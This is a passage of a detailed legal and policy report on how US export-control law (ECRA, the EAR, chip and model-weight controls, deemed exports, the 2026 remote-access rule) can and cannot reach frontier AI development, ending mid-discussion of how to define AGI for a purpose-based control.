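# Export controls on frontier AI development: what they can reach and how to define the target

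## What export controls are and how they came to cover AI

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item goes abroad or reaches certain persons or uses. The controls on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern "dual-use" items. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2019), an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. A processor used to train a translation program is dual-use because a weapons laboratory could use it too.

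In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. It gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The act's stated purposes include limiting the spread of weapons, furthering US foreign policy, and restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security.

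Since October 2022 BIS has used these powers to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. It has since tried to control trained models, access to models, and computing power that foreign companies rent. Some lawmakers and researchers want to use export controls to stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Neither term has an agreed legal definition. How far export law could serve that aim depends a good deal on what its ordinary terms cover.

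### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an emailed file. It also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export".

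"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the US accelerator laboratory at Stanford, gives examples of a release: reading specifications or plans, a conversation, and hands-on training with controlled equipment. An engineer working in California on a visa who studies the plans of a controlled chip may therefore receive an export. For software, the rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers execute.

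A "reexport" happens when an item moves from one foreign country to another. The definition in the U.S. Code (2020) also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. A distributor in Malaysia that sends US-controlled chips to a buyer in China is reexporting them and needs any licence the US rules require. An "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use within one foreign country, even if the item stays where it is, as when a company in Singapore sells its servers to a neighbour. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre can now need a licence because it has started serving a different kind of customer with hardware it already has.

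US jurisdiction thus follows the item after the first sale, and the duties fall on foreign companies as well as American ones.

### What triggers a licence requirement

An item usually needs a licence because it is on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the items that need one for at least some destinations. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the University of Arkansas at Little Rock's glossary describes as the identifier for items under BIS's licensing authority. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Computers that contain such chips have the number 4A090.

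For chips, the list relies heavily on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from escaping the control by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision.

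Whether a listed item needs a licence then depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The AI rules usually name Macau alongside that group.

News reports often confuse a licence requirement with the policy for reviewing licence applications. The requirement obliges an exporter to apply for a licence, and the review policy sets how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will probably respond. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed only the review policy for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. Exporters to China still needed a licence, but those who met certain conditions moved from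 a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are less inclined to apply when they expect a refusal.

There are also licence exceptions, which let an exporter who meets their conditions ship without applying for a licence. One exception lets private companies receive controlled chips for development, production or storage before the chips go on to permitted customers.

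Some licence requirements depend on who will receive the item. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement covers a Chinese firm's Thai subsidiary, even though Thailand is not under an embargo.

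An end-use control depends instead on what the recipient will do with the item. Under the rule of November 2026, for example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Such controls depend on the exporter's "knowledge", but BIS does not let exporters avoid a control by choosing not to find out. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that cannot or will not give enough information about its customers is a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

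BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by writing to it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this "is-informed" letter as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barring it from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. The letter took effect immediately, without a published rule, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic disabled both models late that day. The letter also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. A second letter two weeks later, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted those employees and a list of named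 organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule lets a US agency regulate a chip that has never been in the United States. It brings a foreign-made item under the EAR when the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose major equipment is. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in AGORA, sets out two tests for advanced chips. The product test covers what the item is and how its maker produced it, and the destination test is now met by any location in the world. If a Taiwanese factory makes an advanced chip with American equipment, the seller therefore needs a BIS licence to send it to China. Without this rule, the chip controls would miss much of their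 target, because the best American-designed chips are made largely in Taiwan.

### How developers make and run a model

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that combines them with the user's input. The weights start out random, and the model is useless until it is trained. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The model predicts each next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold much of what can be learned from the text.

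In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example answers, ratings of the model's replies, or problems whose solutions a program can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also improve the model's reasoning and use of software tools. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. People other than the original developer can fine-tune a model if they have its weights.

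Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to produce an answer one token at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the accompanying software and enough hardware can do this without repeating the training. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or rented machines and sells access over the internet.

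All of these stages consume computing power, or "compute". The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for pre-training at

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The six comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out the adjustments. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.) Pre-training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference needs only the first two operations, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. After about 30 billion such answers, the developer has used as much compute running the model as pre-training it.

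The law uses both this total and a chip's speed, which are easy to confuse. Training compute is an amount of work, while TPP measures how fast a chip can do it. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, ten thousand of them would finish the training run above in about 17 days, and one thousand would take about 174. A limit on the number or speed of chips makes a given run slower and more expensive, but a developer willing to wait may still complete it.

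### Why governments reach for computing power

Developers also need data, research ideas and skilled people, all of which are hard to stop at a border. Data and published methods are easy to copy, and researchers can change employers or countries. A finished model is also easy to copy because it is a file. Advanced chips, by contrast, are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship, and officials can in principle count them.

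The chips also have few suppliers. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index for the last quarter of 2025, in which Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google for 18 and Amazon for 11. These shares evidently reflect who designed the chips, not who owns or rents them, since Nvidia sells most of its chips to others. That makes them useful for export control, because a government with authority over these three American companies has authority over the design of nearly all this hardware. Chipmaking equipment is similarly concentrated, with the United States, Europe and Japan producing 89 percent of the market's value and five companies dominating it. China, by the same account, has advantages in data, manufacturing and trained people, which leaves compute as one of the few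 scarce inputs that its rivals can withhold.

Chips can be counted only imperfectly, though. American Action Forum itself reports that smuggled chips keep reaching forbidden destinations, mainly because enforcers cannot track them at scale. It expects controls to slow China's progress but not stop it.

A developer can also use chips without owning them. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes "remote access" as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. No chip crosses a border in such a rental. But Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud companies already meter their customers' use to bill them and can cut off access while a job is running, which nobody can do with chips after delivery.

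### From chips to models

The first AI controls covered hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The letter to Anthropic concerned access to models, and the most recent rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns rented compute.

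Many accounts date the end of the AI Diffusion Rule to May 2025, but BIS announced then only that it would not enforce the rule, and the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The November 2026 rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order had substituted that name for "artificial intelligence". In US government documents, the term now covers all AI, including ordinary systems, and does not mean superintelligence in the sense given above.

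Most of the rules in the table are "interim final rules", which take effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult before it regulates, which helps explain how often the rules have changed.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
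| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases rules that reinforce the 2022 chip controls | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, on chips worldwide and certain model weights | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
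| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Harvard Law Review |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

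## Which AI development export law can reach

US export law can make it hard for a foreign laboratory to get the hardware for a large training run, and it can limit which foreigners take part in an American laboratory's work. It gives the government almost no power over an American company that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff, however capable the model is. Export law applies when an item crosses a border, is transferred to a new user or use abroad, or reaches a foreign person, and a company can train a model without any of these happening.

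### What Congress authorised

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the President two powers, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. The first is to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The second is to control the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only those related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Until December 2022, the last category covered only military intelligence services.

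AI is not one of those subjects, so the second power does not cover an American researcher who moves to Paris and helps a commercial laboratory train a model, unless the work supports something on the list. BIS has stretched such links before. Since October 2022 it has required US persons to get a licence before they support advanced chipmaking in China, reasoning that the chips could serve weapons programmes. It might make a similar finding about advanced AI, but that finding would have to concern weapons or a foreign security service, not just AGI.

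Congress also limited the purposes of the controls. Under the policy statement in the U.S. Code (2021), the government may use them only after full consideration of the economic effects, and only as far as necessary to restrict militarily significant exports or to further foreign policy. The policy also aims to maintain American leadership in science and technology, and the government must use its authority to further all the objectives together. A rule to keep advanced AI from China's military fits these objectives easily, but a rule to stop everyone, including Americans, from building superintelligence fits them badly. The drafter of the second rule could argue that superintelligence would endanger the United States no matter who built it, but ECRA addresses the danger of exporting a technology, not the danger of building it.

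Section 4817, on "emerging and foundational technologies", looks more promising at first. According to the text on govinfo, the President must run a continuing interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. They must also invite public comment. The Commerce Department then sets controls, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. This includes China, which is under a US arms embargo. The department can also impose interim controls by informing a single company that it needs a licence.

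A training method could in principle go through this process, but the result would still be a control on export, reexport or in-country transfer. Identifying a technology as essential does not give the department authority over its domestic use.

The Commerce Department was also slow to use the provision. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that officials had asked for comments in 2019 and 2020 but had not produced the required lists, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. In June 2026 the department cited section 4817 in its letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the section supports that use.

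### A foreign laboratory buying chips

Export law is strongest against a foreign laboratory that still needs to buy its hardware. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four grounds of US jurisdiction. The first two cover items of US origin and items exported from the United States. The third covers foreign goods with more than a minimal share of American content, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for sanctioned destinations. The fourth is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to goods with no American content.

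If a laboratory in Shenzhen orders a thousand Nvidia chips from Taiwan, the seller needs a licence, even if the order comes through a subsidiary in Singapore. The laboratory might then design its own chip and ask a Taiwanese factory to make it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule of November 2026 requires the factory to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized".

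The laboratory could turn to a factory in China, but that factory needs chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the bureau's jurisdiction to more equipment made outside the United States. A single American chip can now be enough to give BIS jurisdiction over some machines bound for embargoed countries. BIS can thus obstruct the laboratory's training run at several points without regulating training itself.

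A British laboratory, by contrast, will generally need no licence to buy advanced chips for its own models, because the November 2026 rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for those chips with controls on particular destinations, owners and uses. This is current policy, and ECRA would let BIS require a licence for Britain too if it could justify one under the act's purposes.

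### A foreign laboratory with its own chips

Chips that were subject to US regulations when sold remain subject to them afterwards, so a new use of chips already installed abroad can need a licence, as the National Law Review notes. A drafter could use this rule to make training certain models a restricted end use. Foreign owners of US-regulated chips would then have to apply for a licence before switching the chips to training those models.

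The argument is weaker against a laboratory that has trained models on its chips from the start, because beginning a larger run does not obviously change how it uses them. The November 2026 rule already raises a related problem. It requires data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a licence within 90 days if they wish to continue, but, as WilmerHale points out, BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

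Chips made without any American technology are beyond US jurisdiction. To get them, a Chinese laboratory would need a Chinese design made in a Chinese factory with equipment that has no American link, which is difficult. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been produced in breach of US rules, and that companies using them risked violating the rules themselves. The warning may deter a multinational company, but a Chinese laboratory with no American business has much less to lose. ECRA states that one country's controls are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere, and it requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing foreign alternatives.

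### A domestic laboratory training at home

When an American company buys Nvidia chips to train a model in Texas, bringing them from Taiwan into the United States is an import. The installed chips have not been exported, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, and there can be no "in-country transfer" because that term applies only within a foreign country. As written, the November 2026 rule does not even cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre.

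The company's staff, all US citizens, then collect the data, train the model and test it. The company keeps the weights on its own machines. Nothing has left the country or reached a foreign person, so the company needs no export licence. It still wouldn't need one if it used a thousand times more training compute or announced that it was building superintelligence.

Export law may apply when the company wants to use the model abroad. If it copies the weights to a data centre in Ireland, it exports them, though the export may not need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS removed the entry in November 2026, so any licence requirement would now have to come from another control, such as an embargo or a letter to the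 company.

Whether export law can reach sales of access to foreign users is even more doubtful, because BIS has historically held that remote use of hosted software is not an export. Even if BIS can restrict these sales, doing so would affect training only indirectly. A company that expects less foreign revenue has less reason to pay for an expensive training run, but a large home market or a government contract may still justify one.

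This gap matters a great deal for any plan to stop AGI because several leading developers are American. Other countries' export laws leave a similar gap. A Chinese export control, for example, does not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model in Hangzhou.

### A domestic laboratory with foreign staff

Export law can reach an American company's work when it employs foreign persons, because showing them controlled technology or source code is a deemed export. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

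An Indian researcher working in California on a visa may run training jobs on controlled chips without a licence, since the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* distinguishes operating a controlled item from receiving the technology behind it. If she studies the design of an advanced chip, her employer may need a licence. If she reads her employer's unpublished training code, the employer has made a deemed export to India, but it needs a licence only if a control covers that code and that destination. Her access to the weights is a harder case, because it is not settled that weights are "technology". BIS classified them that way in entry 4E091, which it has since removed.

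A broad deemed-export control could disrupt a laboratory that relies on foreign researchers, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic briefly threatened to do. But the laboratory could give the work to citizens and permanent residents and continue the same training run. The excluded researchers might take their skills to a laboratory abroad, which would work against the policy's aim of slowing foreign development.

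### Published research and open weights

Much of the knowledge behind AI is outside the regulations because it is public. The eCFR's *Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website, placing it in an open library or distributing it at an open conference is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers with the intention of publishing it. A separate exclusion in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers the results of fundamental research intended for publication, but not controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work.

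The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, reads these provisions as exempting most open-source software. The same reasoning covers open-weight models whose licences do not restrict redistribution. A developer could therefore exempt a model from the regulations by releasing its weights to everyone, including the people a control was meant to exclude.

BIS could narrow the exclusion, as it has for other products. Some published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code meets further conditions. Files posted online also remain controlled if they are ready to load into a machine that makes a firearm or its frame or receiver. The firearms exception is the closer precedent for model weights because it covers files used mainly to make something.

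ECRA bars BIS from controlling items that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects, which include "information or informational materials" in any format, subject to exceptions. Whether model weights qualify is unsettled.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment may set another limit. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. An order of November 1996 moved it to the Commerce Control List (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, meaning that people must get official permission before speaking.

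In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the plaintiff in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The judges objected that licensing officials had too much discretion and applicants had too few procedural safeguards. They also stressed that they were not treating all software as expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told the lower court to consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

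These rulings are weaker precedents than people sometimes suggest. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the court ruled again. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back for reconsideration under the relaxed rules. In 1996 a district court in Washington, D.C., had rejected a challenge by Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export encryption code on a disk after the government had allowed its export in a printed book.

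Opponents of AI controls can argue that researchers publish weights for much the same reason Bernstein wanted to publish code, so that others can examine and improve their work. They can also point out that ECRA gives officials discretion, under which they may impose a licence requirement by confidential letter, and that the act excludes ordinary judicial review.

The main reply to the argument that model weights are protected speech is that nobody reads billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. On this view, weights are closer to object code, and a government that controls them is regulating what they do. Courts might then apply the test the Sixth Circuit proposed for encryption code. Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burden speech no more than necessary. A control on selling a closed model's weights to a foreign military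 would probably pass, but a licence requirement for papers about training methods probably would not. It is hard to predict whether a ban on releasing open weights would pass. Chip controls largely avoid the speech problem, which is a good reason for drafters to prefer them.

### Powers that reach domestic development

The US government has already used another statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to seek information about domestic AI training. The Act lets the President gather information about the industries on which national defence depends, and President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, the order required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria,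 this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

These companies had to report on their training activities, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring regular reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule.

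The reporting duty covered purely domestic training runs, even those that had not yet started, which no export control could reach. But it could require only information, so a company that reported a dangerous test result could lawfully carry on training. Critics thought even the reporting went too far, because Congress wrote the act to secure defence supplies, not to supervise commercial software. Supporters answered that the government cannot plan for national defence without knowing what the leading models can do.

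Other parts of the act let the President put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities. A President might try to use these powers to divert chips from a private training run, but that would be a new use of a law meant to secure production. Congress must also renew most of the act periodically, whereas ECRA has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes.

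Congress could go much further with a licensing statute, which could require a company to get permission before a large training run, make permission depend on safety tests, and punish anyone who trained without it. The Atomic Energy Act works roughly this way for nuclear reactors, which need a licence for domestic use as well as for export. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI. BIS could not easily claim this power by reading ECRA broadly, because under the "major questions" doctrine courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance.

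A safety statute can allow developers to train models but impose duties on how they do it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut the model down. Such a law can govern a domestic laboratory directly, but it has little power over a foreign one that does no business in the state. The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence to train, but it places duties on providers of powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the providers trained them.

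### What other governments control

The foreign direct product rule extends US authority to factories in other countries, but American officials still depend on those countries' governments. A Dutch or Japanese company can comply more easily when its own law requires the same thing, and local officials can inspect its records.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has kept those machines from China, and since September 2023 it has also required export licences for some of ASML's less advanced ones. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. BIS tightened its equipment rules that October, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese controls, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

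Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-technology goods, and in 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted recipients. The European Union has a common list of dual-use items, but its member states issue the licences and may add national controls, as the Netherlands did. All these governments can withhold chips or the means of making them. Like the United States, they would need other laws to stop a domestic laboratory from training a model within their borders.

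China's own Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. China has since required export licences for gallium, germanium and several rare earths, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth rules that would have covered some foreign products made with Chinese materials or technology, much as the American rules do, but it suspended them the next month. China also restricts exports of some AI technology, and in 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok. These powers let China retaliate against countries that restrict its access to chips, and they could help it keep its own advances from leaving the country.

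The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum for coordinating controls on dual-use technology. Its 42 member countries agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. It makes decisions by consensus, so a single member can block an addition to the lists. Russia is a member, and agreement on new controls has become very difficult since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China and Taiwan are outside the group, so its decisions do not bind two governments that matter greatly for AI hardware.

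ECRA nevertheless requires the Secretary of State, under section 4817, to propose any newly identified technology to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not added it within three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control unilaterally. The United States and its allies have increasingly avoided this delay by adopting similar national controls in parallel. In 2025 the EU added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to its common list, although Wassenaar had not agreed on them. Parallel action is faster, but each government writes its own definitions and exceptions, so a buyer can look for the country with the least restrictive rules.

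## Defining the target by purpose: AGI, superintelligence and military use

An export control meant to stop AGI has to define it in terms that an exporter or licensing officer can apply. One way is to define it by what the developer is trying to build. US law already restricts some exports based on what the buyer will do with the item, and these controls work fairly well when the buyer is a military intelligence service. They would work much worse against AGI, because a company that wants to build AGI buys the same chips and does much the same training as a company that wants to build a better chatbot.

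### What governments say they want to prevent

US officials have given several reasons for controlling AI hardware. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the chip controls as a way to limit weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also cited cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised that rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

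Each of these purposes would put the line in a different place. Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a general model that writes code well. A control meant to keep AI out of weapons programmes would let the company buy chips until a weapons laboratory became its customer. The same control would cover a nuclear institute that simulates explosions, or a small biology model that could help someone design a pathogen, though neither needs to be close to AGI. If the aim is to hinder military intelligence, the customer matters even more. An army's intelligence bureau would need a licence for a translation model that is harmless in a travel app.

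Whether a model can serve a cyber purpose depends on its skill. The ability to find flaws in software can be used to attack it or repair it, so the control would have to cover the coding model regardless of who its customers were. Leaving out a British model with the same skill would also be hard to justify.

Controls meant to protect a technological lead cover more Chinese companies than controls with the other purposes would, and no American ones. The coding company becomes a target because it is Chinese and competent, and officials need not show any military use. But officials can cite the same purpose either to deny foreigners American chips or to sell them chips so that they depend on American technology. In its press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) committed the United States to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

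A government that wants to prevent AGI everywhere would also have to stop its own companies from building it. This conflicts with the goal of keeping a technological lead in the most capable AI.

In practice, US policy has mixed these purposes. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. BIS has an argument for treating the two together. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) refers to China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. If the policy works as intended, a Chinese buyer's civilian purpose today gives little assurance against military use later. Critics can fairly answer that American AI companies also sell to the US military, and that by this reasoning no Chinese company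 could prove its purpose was civilian.

The sale of H200 chips to China gave BIS a chance to separate military from civilian purposes case by case. The January 2026 policy required an exporter to show that the sale did not breach the controls on military users and uses, and that the buyer would screen its own remote customers (Federal Register, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the New York Times found the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies, some of them tied to suppliers of China's military. The approvals also covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies, though by May 2026 the sellers had not delivered any of these chips. Tencent runs games and a messaging service, so a licensing officer could truthfully have recorded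 a civilian purpose.

### The policy statement of May 2025

The closest US precedent for a purpose test on AI training is a policy statement that BIS published on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In it, BIS explained how existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply when someone trains an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The statement created no new licence requirement.

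BIS described three situations in which a licence may be required. An exporter may need one if it knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train a model for such a customer, and that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. A cloud company that already has the chips may need one before using them for such training. A US person may need one before helping with the training, even if no chip is transferred.

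A purpose-based control therefore depends on what the exporter knows about the customer and the model's future use. "Knowledge" is broader here than in ordinary speech because it includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders two thousand chips, and its main tenant has a contract to train a model for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, which the US regulations name as a military-intelligence user. An exporter who has seen the contract knows enough about the model's purpose from the customer's identity, and doesn't have to understand the model or guess how good it will be. If the exporter has heard only that the tenant works for "a government client" in Beijing, that is a warning sign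 and the exporter must ask further.

Suppose the tenant is a Chinese start-up training a chatbot, with no military customers and perhaps no plans for any. A year later it publishes the weights, and an army research institute fine-tunes them for intelligence work. In a similar case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a military-intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Nobody who sold chips to Meta could have known about that use when they sold them.

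It is also unclear what the exporter must think highly probable. Over several years, some military office will probably try any good Chinese model. If that is enough, the test covers nearly every capable Chinese developer, whatever the purpose of the training. If the exporter must know of a particular planned use, the test covers very few.

BIS seems to have concluded that the test was too narrow. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs to know where a data centre's customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they receive. What the customers train makes no difference, with one exception. Holland & Knight report that the rule exempts computing power supplied only for "commercial recommender systems", which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Anyone who relies on the exemption must also file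 a report.

Purpose is a more useful criterion in this exemption than in the policy statement, because the party that wants the benefit has to show that its use is narrow. Under the policy statement, someone has to know that a use is dangerous. A recommender system is also easy to recognise, since it takes in shoppers' behaviour and puts out a ranked list. If a drafter tried to exempt "chatbots that are not a step towards AGI" in the same way, neither the company nor the official would know how to establish whether a chatbot qualified.

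### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI describe what a finished system can do, but a law meant to prevent AGI needs to apply before anyone has built one. How well a definition works in such a law therefore depends on whether officials can use it before training, who would do the measuring, and whether existing models already meet it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This works well enough in a mission statement, but as a legal test it lacks a list of the work that counts, a measure of autonomy and a body to decide whether a system qualifies. OpenAI and Microsoft ran into the last problem when they made some of Microsoft's contractual rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any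 such declaration. A government and a company facing a ban would find it harder to agree on a panel than two companies with a shared interest in avoiding litigation.

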